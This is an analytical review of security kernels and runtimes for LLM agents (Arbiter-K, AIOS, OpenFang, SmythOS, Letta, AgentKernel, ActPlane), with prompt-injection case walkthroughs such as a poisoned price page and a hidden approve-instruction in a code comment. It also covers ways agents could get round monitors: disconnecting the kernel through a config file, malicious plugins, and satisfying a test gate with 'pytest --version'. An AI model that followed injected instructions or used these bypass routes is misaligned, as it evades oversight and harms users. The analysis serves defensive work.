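In *From Craft to Kernel*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) implement the proposal in software. Their system, Arbiter-K, has 20 instructions in five groups, which they call cores.

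| Core | Instructions | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | GENERATE, DECOMPOSE, REFLECT | Untrusted text, plans and self-criticism from the model |
| Memory | LOAD, STORE, COMPRESS, FILTER, STRUCTURE, RENDER | Loading and storing are deterministic; summarizing and filtering are high-risk |
| Execution | TOOL_CALL, TOOL_BUILD, DELEGATE, RESPOND | Actions that need suitable verification |
| Normative | VERIFY, CONSTRAIN, FALLBACK, INTERRUPT | Checks, recovery plans and requests for human input |
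| Metacognitive | PREDICT_SUCCESS, EVALUATE_PROGRESS, MONITOR_RESOURCES | Two estimates of progress and one fixed check of resource limits |

A parser translates the model's tool calls into instructions in this language and attaches security labels, so the model doesn't have to write in the language itself. In the paper's example, the model's tool call is a shell command that would read a Linux machine's password file and send it to an outside website. The parser turns it into an EXEC instruction labeled with high confidentiality, low trustworthiness and unknown risk. The policy blocks any instruction that combines high confidentiality with low trustworthiness, so the command never runs.

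The sample code allows everything else. If the parser had not recognized the password file and labeled its confidentiality "unknown", the code would have allowed the command. The code is only an illustration, but any real version depends on the parser just as much, so the parser is part of the trusted computing base.

There are three kinds of policy. Some apply to every agent and are written as a finite state machine, a table of which steps may follow each step. Others are specific to a job. For a trading agent, a migration tool adds a rule requiring compliance and risk checks before every order. The kernel also derives rules from earlier runs, such as compressing the context once it passes 50,000 tokens.

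### From a web page to a blocked database command

To follow data between steps, the kernel keeps a registry of security labels and an Instruction Dependency Graph, which records which instructions used the output of which others. Suppose the shop's agent has to look up a supplier's lamp price and update the shop's database:

1. **Search.** The agent finds a page that lists the lamp at $40. Eve has added an instruction to set the shop's price to $1. The kernel labels the page tainted because it came from outside.
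2. **Generate.** The model reads the page and writes a database command that sets the price to $1. The graph links the command to the page, so the command is tainted too.
3. **Execute.** The agent tries to run the command. Database execution is a sink, meaning an instruction that tainted data must not reach, so the kernel blocks it and can tell the model why.
4. **Verify.** To continue, the agent has to submit the command to VERIFY, which can be a person's approval or a strict deterministic check. Passing removes the label, and the command can then run.

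The shop might require every new price to be within 20% of the old one. A price of $1 would fail this check, which would stop Eve's attack.

### How much rests on VERIFY

Even if Eve had never touched the page and the model had written the correct price, the kernel would block the command at step 3, because Wen and colleagues treat all model output as tainted, along with outside data and sensitive local files.

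Let *t* be 1 for tainted data and 0 for clean data. An instruction with inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ produces an output with the label

*t*(output) = max(*t*(*x*₁), …, *t*(*x*ₙ))

except that *t*(output) is always 1 when the model produces it. The model writes the database command, so the command always starts with a label of 1. The rule for sinks then becomes very simple: the command runs if and only if it has passed VERIFY. Whether the agent read Eve's page, an honest page or no page at all makes no difference. Tether's label for the context is more informative because it depends on what the agent has read.

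Security therefore depends on what VERIFY checks, and Wen and colleagues specify little about that. The 20% rule stops a price of $1 but not a price of $35, and Shivakumar and colleagues found that closing such gaps can take several attempts. A person could do the check instead, but human reviewers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands.

Clearing the label is also a problem because a price that is safe to write to the database may still be confidential, and a check designed for the database doesn't test whether the agent may email the price to a competitor. A safe design would clear data for one sink at a time, but Wen and colleagues describe only removing the label.

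They also propose giving each session a "reliability budget" for checks. From least to most resource-intensive, the levels are no check, fixed patterns, a small language model, a large language model and a person. The kernel chooses a level based on how critical the action is and how much budget remains. Two of these levels are model judges, so the kernel is then deterministic only in the limited sense that Microsoft's ACS is. A long session could also use most of its budget before it reaches its most dangerous action. The experiments do not test these budgets.

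The prototype probably doesn't apply the sink rule as strictly as the paper describes. In the tests below, it allowed most harmless tool calls, even though a tool call is by definition model output. Either it treats few tools as sinks or its policies rely more on the separate labels for confidentiality and trustworthiness.

### Where the kernel sits

CURE Lab's *ArbiterOS*, the project's code page, explains how to install the kernel, which runs as a local server between the agent and its model. The user points the agent to the server's address instead of the model's, so the server can inspect the model's replies before the agent acts on them.

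This is a neat way to add checks to OpenClaw without changing its code. The kernel runs in its own process, and nobody has to remember to attach a check to each tool. But the kernel can inspect only what the model requests, so it would miss the theft inside Eve's commit script, and a malicious OpenClaw skill could evade it the same way.

OpenClaw sends its traffic to the kernel at an address stored in a configuration file on the user's computer. An agent that can edit this file might be able to disconnect the kernel, so the file needs protection too. Zou and colleagues propose a rival kernel with mandatory adapters for tools and storage as well as the model.

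The prototype has 28,914 lines of Python, which is small for an operating system but large for a program people hope to verify completely. Wen and colleagues report no proofs about it.

### Replaying 1,914 dangerous steps

Wen and colleagues tested Arbiter-K with OpenClaw and with NanoBot, a lighter personal assistant. They used recordings of successful attacks, 539 from AgentDojo and 1,375 from Agent-SafetyBench, another benchmark of unsafe agent behavior. A reviewer identified a dangerous step in each recording. The researchers then restored everything up to that step, presented the dangerous tool call and checked whether the system blocked it.

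For harmless actions, they used 255 steps from AgentDojo and 57 cases they wrote themselves. NanoBot doesn't support all of OpenClaw's tools, so its harmless set contained only 194 of these 312 cases.

| Setup | Dangerous steps blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw alone | 6.17% (118 of 1,914) | 7.1% (22 of 312) |
| OpenClaw with Arbiter-K | 92.95% (1,779 of 1,914) | 11.2% (35 of 312) |
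| NanoBot alone | 1.41% | 0% (0 of 194) |
| NanoBot with Arbiter-K | 94.20% | About 1% (see below) |

The improvement was 92.79 percentage points on NanoBot and 86.78 points on OpenClaw. The paper's abstract uses the NanoBot figure.

The low starting points result partly from how Wen and colleagues chose the cases. An attack that OpenClaw's own rules stopped would not have succeeded, so it was less likely to enter the test. The 6.17% is therefore a poor estimate of how many attacks OpenClaw stops in general. The 92.95% doesn't have this problem, although it too applies only to attacks like those in these two benchmarks.

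Most of the attacks Arbiter-K missed used tools that look harmless, such as fetching a web page or reading a file. But fetching a page, for example, can send out stolen data in the web address.

Wen and colleagues also report that the parser assigned a type and a risk label to all 36 shell commands in the attack recordings. This is weak evidence for coding agents, which use the shell constantly, because the sample is small and the test did not check whether the labels were correct.

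### The cost in harmless actions

Adding Arbiter-K to OpenClaw reduced the number of harmless actions that passed from 290 to 277 of 312. With both sets of rules active, the system blocked a much larger share of the 57 handwritten cases (16, or 28.07%) than of the 255 AgentDojo steps (19, or 7.45%). The paper's table labels the group with the higher rate "Agent-SafetyBench", but the percentages match the handwritten cases exactly.

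The handwritten cases cover email, calendars, messaging and reminders, which is much closer to what people use OpenClaw for. An assistant that blocked more than a quarter of such actions would be annoying to use. Much of the blocking came from OpenClaw's own rules, which blocked 12 of the 57 cases by themselves, while Arbiter-K's rules alone blocked 7. According to Wen and colleagues, the additional false alarms mostly involved messages to outsiders, changes to calendars and work passed to other sessions. Reading, browsing and file handling were almost never affected.

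Even the overall rate of 11.2% is high for everyday use. If 1% of an agent's actions were dangerous, only about 8% of the blocks on OpenClaw would be correct, by the formula used for Ge's judges.

NanoBot's results look much better, but the paper reports them inconsistently. The text gives 192 passes out of 194. The table gives false-positive rates of 6.00% for the 168 AgentDojo steps and 3.85% for the 26 handwritten cases, or about 11 blocked actions in total. A misplaced decimal point would explain the difference, because 0.60% of 168 and 3.85% of 26 are each about one action. Even if 192 is right, NanoBot was tested on fewer than half of the handwritten cases, so its rate isn't comparable with OpenClaw's.

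### What a replay leaves out

Replaying fixed steps gives every system the same 1,914 decisions, so any difference in the score comes from the rules. A live agent may take a different route each time, and two systems might never face the same dangerous action.

But in a live run, the agent reacts to a block. If Arbiter-K blocks the command that sets the lamp's price to $1, the model might drop the change, ask the user, or try to make the same change through a script. The replay counts the block as a success and stops there, so it can't measure how often the agent gets around a block, how often it still completes the user's real task, or how well an attacker does after learning the rules.

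When Arbiter-K blocks a step, it is supposed to help the agent recover by sending it a short explanation. Wen and colleagues calculated that the explanation would take about 250 to 300 tokens, and that 58% to 74% of each recorded run came before the blocked step and could be kept. So there is work worth saving, but the calculation doesn't show whether agents make good use of the explanation, because no agent had to continue after the block. The abstract also mentions rollback, but the experiments cover only this feedback.

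Another test covered 539 whole runs on OpenClaw. Arbiter-K blocked at least one step in 98.33% of them, compared with 23.01% for OpenClaw alone. The first block also typically came earlier, halfway through the run instead of 80% of the way. These runs also look like recordings, although Wen and colleagues call them end-to-end. Both setups had exactly 3,198 steps, and agents that reacted to being blocked would almost certainly have taken different numbers of steps.

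A run can also contain a block that didn't stop the attack. Arbiter-K blocked 37.4% of all steps, or more than two per run, and the test didn't measure how many of the blocked steps were harmless. OpenClaw's own rules blocked something in 23% of the runs, but in the replay of dangerous AgentDojo steps they blocked no more than about 7% for any of the three models reported. Many of their blocks must therefore have been on other steps.

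The recordings came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, all of which now have successors. This matters less for a replay than for a live test, since a command is equally dangerous whichever model wrote it. But far fewer of these attacks succeed against newer models, so the kernel would prevent less harm than the percentages suggest, while its false alarms might continue. A revised version of the paper kept the same figures. CURE Lab has added a result for a newer model, GPT-5.2, whose score on the WildClawBench benchmark rose from 55% to 100%. The lab describes the metric as "warning-oriented", and Wang's experiments showed that a warning may not stop anything.

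### What the dependency graph adds

Arbiter-K's main technical idea is that the kernel should judge an action by where its data came from. Wen and colleagues tested the parts of the policy separately on OpenClaw, which makes it possible to ask how much this idea contributed:

| Active rules | Dangerous steps blocked |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw's own rules | 6.2% |
| Relational policy, which considers connections between steps | 86.7% |
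| Unary gate, which considers one action at a time | 93.0% |
| All three | 92.95% |

The unary gate alone did as well as the complete system. The relational policy would have done quite well by itself, but adding it to the gate did not measurably improve interception. Wen and colleagues conclude that the gains come from Arbiter-K's policies and not from OpenClaw's rules. The results support that conclusion, but not the stronger claim that the system works because it tracks data between steps.

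The gate may use labels that the tracking produced, in which case the tracking helped indirectly. Wen and colleagues would have to run the gate without the propagated labels to find out, and they report no such test.

The dependency graph may still be useful. The benchmark may contain few attacks that need it, such as leaks like the one through Slack in Microsoft's example, where no single step looks dangerous. Reviewers picked out a dangerous step in each recording, and a step that a reviewer can pick out will often look dangerous by itself, such as a command to delete files.

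A better test would use pairs of runs that end in the same action, where the earlier steps make one harmless and the other harmful. Tether's two uploads of the same report are such a pair. A gate that checks only the final action must block both runs or neither, so if it intercepted 93% of the harmful runs, its false-positive rate on the harmless ones would also be 93%. If the dependency graph works as intended, it would do much better, and a few hundred such pairs would be enough to test this.

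## AgentKernel and the agent runtimes it is compared with

Arbiter-K inspects the traffic between an agent and its model. AgentKernel, a design by Zou and colleagues, would also control the agent's tools and stored memory. They call it the first "trust-native" operating system for agents and compare it with projects that already use the operating-system name or idea. AIOS, OpenFang, SmythOS and Letta, four of these projects, are runtimes that mostly provide services to agents. They differ a lot in how far they govern what agents do.

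### AIOS

AIOS is a research system for running many agents on limited hardware. Suppose 250 agents share one model that can process only one prompt at a time. According to *AIOS* (Mei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), agents in ordinary frameworks send their prompts at any time. Prompts that don't fit in the graphics card's memory fail, and the agents retry them until they succeed.

AIOS puts a kernel between agents and the resources they share. It breaks each request into "system calls", such as `llm_generate`, `mem_read` and `tool_run`, and a scheduler places each call in a queue. The kernel handles calls in order of arrival or by giving agents turns. With turns, it can interrupt a long answer, save the unfinished text and continue later. When an agent's memories take up too much space, the kernel moves the least recently used ones to disk. It also limits how many copies of a tool run at once.

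In Mei and colleagues' tests, a set of coding tasks took 152.1 minutes without AIOS, 74.2 minutes when AIOS handled requests in order of arrival, and 77.3 minutes when requests took turns. The average wait fell from 9.8 minutes to about 3. But the baseline was weak because it wasted a lot of time on failed attempts, and a simple queue in front of the model might have achieved much of the gain.

None of the tests measured security. AIOS checks the format of a tool's arguments, as the orchestration frameworks do, but its access manager is narrower in scope. It puts agents into privilege groups, and an agent may read another agent's data only if it belongs to that agent's group. The access manager also asks the user to confirm irreversible operations, such as deleting a file.

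The sample code for the group check tests the wrong group. Suppose the online shop lets its support agent read the billing agent's memory. The function should check whether the support agent is in the billing agent's group, but it checks the support agent's own group and ignores the billing agent. The permitted request therefore fails, but if somebody adds the support agent to its own group, the function approves the support agent's requests for every agent's data. The sample code for reading memory and running tools doesn't call this check.

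Sample code in a paper can differ from the released program, but AIOS's documentation doesn't suggest that the program is much more complete. AIOS's *Access* marks two planned kinds of access list as "TBD" and describes the access manager as still under development. Zou and colleagues, who are promoting a rival, found only a stub for permissions in the code and no authentication on the server that receives agents' requests. AIOS's documentation largely supports their findings on this point.

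### OpenFang

OpenFang runs agents on schedules, without waiting for a user's prompt. Its ready-made agents, called Hands, can look for sales leads, manage social media accounts or operate a browser. The whole system is a single program of about 32 megabytes.

OpenFang has the most security features of the four runtimes. Its *Security Overview* lists 16 systems, including a sandbox that runs tool code in WebAssembly, a format for running compiled code in isolation. The sandbox limits the code's instruction count and running time, and checks its permissions when it requests something from the host program. LibreFang's *Security Model & Sandboxing*, which documents what appears to be an offshoot of OpenFang, describes a further check before an agent creates a child agent. Hands can also include approval steps. For example, according to OpenFang, the browser Hand needs approval before it buys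 anything.

OpenFang's claim that its defenses operate without a single point of failure is hard to accept, because they share one program and the sandbox also depends on an outside WebAssembly engine. OpenFang version 0.6.9 updated that engine to fix a bug that could make it crash.

According to Zou and colleagues, the permission checks and audit log are mandatory for agents that OpenFang hosts. An outside agent can connect to OpenFang, but OpenFang doesn't control that agent's model calls, memory or tools. AgentKernel would have the same limit, because it can't govern an agent whose actions don't pass through it.

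### SmythOS and Letta

SmythOS calls itself "The Linux of AI Agents". It gives developers one interface to many services, so the code for saving a file is the same whether the file goes to a local disk or Amazon's cloud.

Every request for a protected resource in SmythOS carries the requester's identity, called an access candidate. The runtime then provides a version of the service limited to that candidate. For example, if two agents both save a file called `data.txt`, they get two separate files. According to SmythOS, a resource without an access list is closed to everyone.

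SmythOS's *SRE Security Model* says the architecture enforces this isolation automatically, but that is true only for code that uses the interface. The runtime is a library inside the developer's program, and Zou and colleagues point out that other code there can reach the underlying service directly. Bypassing the interface may be even easier in SmythOS's example of an article-writing agent, where one of the agent's skills reads the key for Pinecone, a database service, from the program's environment. Any code with that key can contact Pinecone without going through SmythOS.

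Letta, formerly called MemGPT, specializes in long-term memory. Its agents run on a server and use tools to archive, retrieve and edit their own memories, which lets them work with more information than fits in the context window.

Letta's main control over actions is human approval. According to Letta's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) tools*, the agent pauses before it runs a tool that the developer has marked as requiring approval, while unmarked tools run immediately. The approval requirement applies only to tools on Letta's server. Letta considers tools on the user's side implicitly approved because the user's software has to run them, but that software could do so without asking anyone. A program with the right key can also turn off the approval requirement with a single request to Letta's API.

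| Runtime | What it mainly manages | Checks on agents | Are they mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOS | Access to models, memory and tools | Privilege groups and user confirmation | No, and they are unfinished |
| OpenFang | Scheduled agents and sandboxed tools | Permissions, approvals and an audit log | For agents it hosts, according to Zou and colleagues |
| SmythOS | Storage, models and other services | Access lists for each agent | Only for code that uses its interface |
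| Letta | Long-term memory | Approval of marked tools | No, developers choose them for each tool |

These checks mostly concern whose data an agent can reach or which tools it can use, and none of them determines whether a refund should be $50 or $5,000.

### One attack, four defenses

AgentKernel has two trusted services. A remote registry issues identities to agents, and a local kernel holds each agent's private key and applies the rules. The agent reaches the outside world through three adapters, one each for the model, tools and storage. Zou and colleagues divide the kernel's work into identity, perception, cognition and execution.

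Their main example is a company with three agents. A coordinator asks a reviewer to check a proposed code change and asks a deployer to release it if the review is favorable. Suppose Eve proposed the change, which contains malicious code, and added a comment with a hidden instruction to approve it. AgentKernel would respond in four steps:

1. **Identity.** Each agent has a signed card that names its developer, code, operator and place of deployment. The kernel uses the cards to confirm that the coordinator requested the review, and it gives the reviewer no permissions that the coordinator lacks.
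2. **Perception.** The kernel labels Eve's comment as coming from outside. It then searches the comment for known attack phrases, has a small language model look for manipulation, and checks the whole conversation for attacks that develop gradually.
3. **Cognition.** If the comment gets through and the reviewer saves a summary of it, the summary carries a label that marks it as untrusted. The deployer later receives the label with the summary.
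4. **Execution.** Fixed rules decide whether the deployment may go ahead, with help from a language model in doubtful cases. The kernel limits which files and network addresses the deployment tool can use, and afterwards compares what the agent planned with what happened.

Eve can ignore some of the four defenses, although Zou and colleagues argue that she would have to defeat them all. The coordinator did request the review, so she doesn't need to impersonate it. She doesn't need to escape the limits on the deployment tool either, because a malicious release can use the same files and addresses as an honest one. She mainly has to get past the filters and the label on the summary, neither of which most frameworks have by default. The label helps only if a rule forbids deployments based on untrusted summaries.

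The identity cards could even help Eve. AgentKernel gives messages from verified agents more initial trust and applies its model filter more strictly to less trusted sources. If Eve's comment hijacks the reviewer, her instruction reaches the deployer in a message from a verified agent, and the card identifies the reviewer as the sender without showing that the instruction came from Eve.

Zou and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether a failure can spread. They state as a design principle that compromising one part doesn't compromise the others, but in their security analysis they accept that a failed identity check can lead to wrong trust levels, then wrong memory labels, and finally overly permissive limits on tools. Each part is supposed to recheck the information it receives, which should catch some of these errors.

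### Permissions by intersection

When several parties set an agent's permissions, AgentKernel allows only what all of them allow:

*S*(effective) = *S*(developer) ∩ *S*(operator) ∩ *S*(context)

Suppose the shop installs a support agent, and the agent has just read a message from a stranger:

| Source of the limit | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| Developer | Read orders, email customers, issue refunds |
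| Operator (the shop) | Read orders, issue refunds, change prices |
| Context (after an untrusted message) | Read orders, email customers |
| **All three together** | **Read orders** |

The shop's permission to change prices has no effect because the developer never declared that ability. If any one permission were enough, the agent could take all four actions.

As in Dantuluri and Sundi's broker, a sub-agent can have only permissions that its parent has, and revoking the parent's card also revokes the sub-agent's. A sub-agent's card can't outlast its parent's.

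Zou and colleagues criticize ordinary policy engines for failing open when a policy is too permissive. Intersection is a good defense against one party's mistake if another party has set a tighter limit. A developer who sells the same agent to a thousand shops, however, has a reason to declare every ability any of them might want, so the developer's limit gives a careless shop little protection. Zou and colleagues acknowledge they haven't worked out who should write these limits.

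The rule works much less well for skills. When an agent combines several skills in a workflow, AgentKernel also takes the intersection of the skills' permissions. Suppose one skill may only read orders and another may only send email. They share no permissions, so a workflow that looks up Bob's order and emails him about it could do neither. The rule would also stop the Slack leak in Microsoft's example, but only by making most useful workflows impossible.

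A better rule would let each skill keep its own permissions within the agent's overall limit and use labels to control what passes between skills. Zou and colleagues may intend something like this, since they want developers to chain tools freely, but they describe a different rule.

### Labels on individual memories

AgentKernel's most interesting idea is how it labels memories. A label has two parts, one for whether the source is trustworthy and one for whether the information is confidential. In the paper's example, a session contains a user's preference (trusted, public), a private email (trusted, secret) and an excerpt from a web page (untrusted, public). A system with one label for the whole session has to use the stricter value of each part:

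(trusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret)

Everything the agent remembers from this session is then labeled both untrusted and secret, including the harmless preference. After a few such sessions, the labels no longer help tell memories apart.

AgentKernel instead labels each memory separately. It divides the conversation into segments with known sources, extracts possible memories and identifies which segments support each one. It then looks for the least strict label that keeps the memory useful. A memory such as "prefers short answers" depends only on the user's preference, so it stays trusted and public.

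The weak point is deciding which segments support a memory. Eve could write a web page that imitates the user's words, so that her false claim appears to come from the user. Zou and colleagues concede that such content can make labels too lenient, and that a single label for the session avoids the problem. They accept the risk because they consider session labels unusable.

That trade may well be worthwhile, but their fallback is weaker than they suggest. They say the limits on tools still apply when a label is wrong. But those limits can't distinguish a file write based on a poisoned memory from a legitimate write, so they can't replace a correct label.

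The definition also has a problem. Zou and colleagues say a memory's label is at least as strict as the labels of all its sources, but they also say the search can return several labels, none stricter than the others. These statements conflict because there is always exactly one least strict label that covers all the sources.

Suppose a private email (trusted, secret) and a web page (untrusted, public) both give the date of a product launch. The label that covers both is (untrusted, secret). A search for the least strict label that still supports the date could return both original labels, because either source alone is enough. This might be a sensible way to treat a fact with two sources, but the soundness argument depends on a label that covers everything the model read, and neither original label does.

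### Limits set before a tool starts

Before a tool runs, AgentKernel works out which files, network addresses and domain lookups it may use:

Allow(*t*) = SemanticEval(*t*, *S*ₘₐₓ, *M*ₜ, taint)

Here *t* is the tool call, *S*ₘₐₓ is the most the agent may ever do, *M*ₜ is the tool's own list of what it needs, and taint stands for the labels on the data involved. Before it starts the tool, the kernel installs these limits through eBPF, which runs small checking programs inside Linux. Any program the tool starts inherits the limits.

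This works well against attacks like the one on Alice. If her agent's commit command can access only the project folder and not the network, Eve's script can't read the private key or send it anywhere, even though the command looks harmless.

But the kernel has to set the right limits in advance. This is easy for a refund tool that contacts one payment service and hard for a shell command that installs a package, since the installer may contact several servers and run scripts that nobody has read. Limits tight enough to stop an attacker would often break the installation.

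The description of enforcement is also unclear. Zou and colleagues say that a tool can't exceed its limits, but also that the kernel monitors the tool and pauses it after a violation. If the pause comes after the forbidden action, the private key may already be exposed.

### The invariants

Zou and colleagues state 11 properties that should always hold. The last column lists an important condition or limit for each.

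| Part | Property | Their argument | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Nobody can forge a card | The registry signs every card | Nobody steals the registry's signing key |
| Identity | A sub-agent never has more authority than its parent | The kernel compares their permissions before issuing a card | The sub-agent has no other credentials |
| Identity | An agent can't deny its recorded actions | The kernel signs the record | The action passed through the kernel |
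| Identity | An attacker can't reuse an old session | Each session uses a new random value and expires | The kernel remains secure |
| Perception | All text that reaches the model has a source label | Every input passes the labeling step first | No other route to the model exists |
| Perception | Evading one filter doesn't help evade the others | The filters examine different features | Nobody has measured this |
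| Cognition | A memory's label covers all its sources | The search finds every supporting segment | The segments are correct |
| Cognition | Agents share memories only with permission | A gateway checks access between agents | No direct route to storage exists |
| Execution | Combining permissions can only narrow them | The kernel takes the intersection | At least one limit is tight enough |
| Execution | No tool exceeds its limits | The limits are in place before the tool starts | Linux enforces them correctly |
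| Execution | The system detects differences between plan and action | The kernel compares the plan with its record | Detection comes after the action |

The identity properties have the best support because they rest mostly on standard cryptography. The claim about filters has the weakest support. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% get past both. Two language-model filters that read the same text could easily make similar mistakes.

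Comparing plans with records is useful even without an attacker. If the shop's agent tells Bob it has issued his refund and the record contains no refund, the kernel can alert somebody. The comparison is less useful against a hijacked agent, which can state a plan that matches the harmful action.

### Can an agent bypass it?

Zou and colleagues say that a compromised agent can't bypass AgentKernel any more than an ordinary program can bypass an operating system's kernel. However, their threat model assumes that attackers can't get around the three adapters, so the central claim is an assumption. They make the company that installs AgentKernel responsible for making it true.

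That is a lot of work, because the shop would have to remove payment keys from configuration files, block direct network connections, and make sure its agent framework has no tool connections of its own. If the shop misses one old payment key, a hijacked agent that can run code could use it to issue refunds, and AgentKernel would have no record of them. This is a realistic worry, since Toyoda and colleagues found that more than half of their test actions went unchecked under a gateway.

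The limits on system calls would close some of these routes, but the guarantee Zou and colleagues state covers only tools and the programs those tools start, not a malicious plugin inside the agent's own process. They also suggest software that checks an installation for open connections around the adapters. This would help a great deal, but they leave building it to future work.

### The same guarantee as an embedded library

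Zou and colleagues fault Microsoft's toolkit for running in the agent's process, but they say AgentKernel can also run as an embedded library. They say its guarantee still holds in that case because the agent has no credentials or direct connections of its own.

This condition isn't enough on its own. Something has to hold the payment key to issue refunds. If AgentKernel is a library in the agent's process, the key is probably in that process's memory, where a malicious plugin could read it. The plugin could also change the code that checks refunds. AgentKernel can keep its identity key in protected hardware, which protects that key from theft but doesn't stop the plugin from rewriting the rules. Some harmful actions, such as deleting a local file, need no key at all.

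The claim holds if the agent can't run its own code, but Microsoft's engine is also hard to tamper with in that case, so the criticism of Microsoft is much weaker.

It also holds if the library only forwards requests to a separate kernel process that keeps the keys and applies the rules, and if something blocks the agent's other routes. Zou and colleagues probably have this in mind, because elsewhere they describe the kernel as a standalone service outside the agent's control. But then process separation provides much of the protection, so they shouldn't treat the form of deployment as secondary.

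### No experiments yet

The paper reports no experiments and links to no code. Zou and colleagues say that speed and security tests are still pending, and they have also deferred machine-checked proofs. Nobody has shown how long it takes to install limits before each tool call, whether the label search is practical with millions of memories, or how many attacks get through. By comparison, Arbiter-K has results from recorded attacks and AIOS has speed measurements, whatever their flaws.

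The whole system would be difficult to prove correct because its trusted computing base includes the registry, the kernel, the adapters, part of Linux and two language-model classifiers. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this base is large and that they haven't measured how well the classifiers resist attack. They suggest that fixed rules and system-call limits might make one of the classifiers unnecessary, which would be a clear improvement.

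They also argue that stronger security makes agents more capable, because companies can safely give them more tools. This is reasonable if the security boundary works, but a company that grants wider permissions because it trusts an untested boundary will suffer more damage if it has a gap.

### The comparison table

Zou and colleagues rate AgentKernel against AIOS, OpenFang, SmythOS, Letta, Microsoft's toolkit and a sandbox called nono. They give AgentKernel the top rating in every category. They based the other ratings on the projects' public documentation and code as of May 2026, and they say these are their own qualitative judgments, which nobody has audited.

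The table is a useful list of features, but it can't show which system is safer. Its rows are the features its designers chose for AgentKernel, so AgentKernel was bound to do well. AgentKernel also gets full credit for features that have only been designed, while the other systems are rated on software that people can run.

The scoring is also inconsistent. Microsoft's toolkit gets no credit for managing tools and workflows because it checks tool calls but doesn't route them or build workflows. AgentKernel also leaves building workflows to other software, yet it gets full credit. OpenFang gets partial credit for a sandbox that doesn't reach the host's kernel, but Letta gets none for its optional sandboxes.

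Scheduling is the clearest case. AIOS has a working scheduler with measured results, while AgentKernel gets the same top mark for a paragraph about keeping simultaneous tasks apart. Zou and colleagues also suggest that AIOS could keep its own scheduler and run on top of AgentKernel. This division is sensible, but agents hosted on AIOS's server run in the same process as its kernel, so AIOS would first have to move them out of that process.

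## ActPlane: enforcing rules in the host operating system

A check on tool calls would miss the theft inside Eve's commit script. CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) describes the same limit in Prempti, a tool-call checker, and recommends monitoring the kernel to see what a program does once it runs.

ActPlane, an open-source system from June 2026, enforces rules in the operating system's kernel. It is designed to enforce the instructions developers write for coding agents, such as "run the tests before committing" (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). AgentKernel would also set its limits on tools in the kernel, but it is still a design.

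Ordinary sandboxes also cover the programs that a command starts. In Claude Code's sandbox, for example, Anthropic says every child process inherits the same file and network limits. But those limits only list the folders and domains an agent may use, so they can't require one event to come before another. When a sandbox refuses something, the agent tends to get an error with no explanation.

### Small programs inside the kernel

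ActPlane uses eBPF, a technology that lets an administrator run small programs inside the Linux kernel without changing the kernel's code. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) describes how eBPF works. The kernel accepts a program only if a component called the verifier establishes that it will finish and use memory safely. The kernel then runs the program at a chosen point, or hook, such as whenever a process opens a file. Programs at different hooks can share tables called maps, which can store information about earlier events.

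The type of hook determines what a rule can do. A hook in the Linux Security Module (LSM) framework runs before an operation and can refuse it, while a tracepoint runs after the operation has happened. Galletta's system, BPFence, rejects any policy that would block an event only a tracepoint can report, and Galletta proved that the monitors it generates follow the policy's formal meaning. Zheng and colleagues offer no such proof for ActPlane. The verifier doesn't replace one, because it protects the kernel from faulty programs but doesn't check whether they enforce the intended policy.

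ActPlane's compiler turns written rules into a compact table, which a fixed eBPF engine reads at each hook. A rule has one of three effects. `notify` sends the agent a message, `block` refuses the operation before it happens, and `kill` ends the process after the operation. If a program were deleting files, `kill` would stop it only after the first file was gone. According to ActPlane's project page, `block` works only if the machine has LSM support for eBPF enabled, and loading the engine requires administrator rights.

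### No commit without passing tests

Here is a version of ActPlane's best-known rule for a Python project:

```
source AGENT = exec "claude"

rule tested-commits-only:
  block exec "git" "commit"
    if AGENT
    unless after exec "pytest" exits 0 since write "**/*.py"
    because "Run pytest until it passes, then commit."
```

The `unless` line is a gate. It opens when `pytest` finishes with exit code 0, which means success, and closes again when anyone edits a Python file. Suppose Alice's agent is fixing a shopping cart:

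1. **Start.** The engine puts the AGENT label on the `claude` process. Every program that process starts inherits the label.
2. **Edit.** The agent changes `cart.py`, so earlier test runs no longer count.
3. **Test.** The agent runs `pytest`. One test fails, the exit code is 1, and the gate stays closed.
4. **Commit.** The agent runs `release.sh`, a script it wrote earlier that ends with `git commit`. A tool-call check would receive only the script's name. When the script tries to start Git, the kernel runs ActPlane's check, which finds the AGENT label and a closed gate. The kernel refuses, and Git never starts.
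5. **Explanation.** The engine reports which rule matched. A program outside the kernel looks up the reason, and a hook in the harness passes it to the model: "Run pytest until it passes, then commit."
6. **Retry.** The agent fixes the bug and runs `pytest` again. The exit code is 0, the gate opens, and the commit goes through.

Both published versions of this rule are slightly weaker. The paper's version uses `kill`, so Git starts and ActPlane then tries to end it. The project page's version uses `block` but leaves out the exit code, so a failed test run also satisfies the rule's condition.

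Even the version above checks only that a command succeeded, not that the tests passed. `pytest --version` prints a version number and exits with code 0, so it would satisfy the rule without running any tests. Zheng and colleagues accept that rules about commands don't cover other ways of doing the same thing. An agent that wrote its own Git client could commit without starting `git`, although ActPlane could still observe the files it wrote and the connections it opened. This is unlikely from an honest agent but possible if the agent has been hijacked.

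Labels can also follow data. A process that reads `.env`, the file where many projects keep passwords, gets a label, and a rule can then block it from opening a network connection. The label spreads through files and child processes, much as in Tether. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, tested a fixed version of ActPlane and found that it had no check at the moment a process sends data. A program could therefore open a connection, read `.env` and then send the passwords.

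The paper is also unclear about how labels are removed. It says that child processes inherit labels and that labels never disappear by default, but it recommends starting a fresh subprocess to clear inherited labels when too many build up. Presumably this works only for labels the agent created itself, since otherwise a hijacked agent could remove the `.env` label by starting another program.

### What 64 projects tell their agents

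Many software projects include a file called `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` with instructions for coding agents. Zheng and colleagues collected these files from 64 popular repositories in May 2026 and split them into 2,116 statements. Language models extracted and labelled the statements, and human reviewers checked a sample of 100.

Of the statements, 64% (1,361) were policies, meaning they required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent does. The rest described the project. Zheng and colleagues then sorted the policies by what a system would have to observe to enforce them:

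| What the policy concerns | Example | Share of policies |
|---|---|---|
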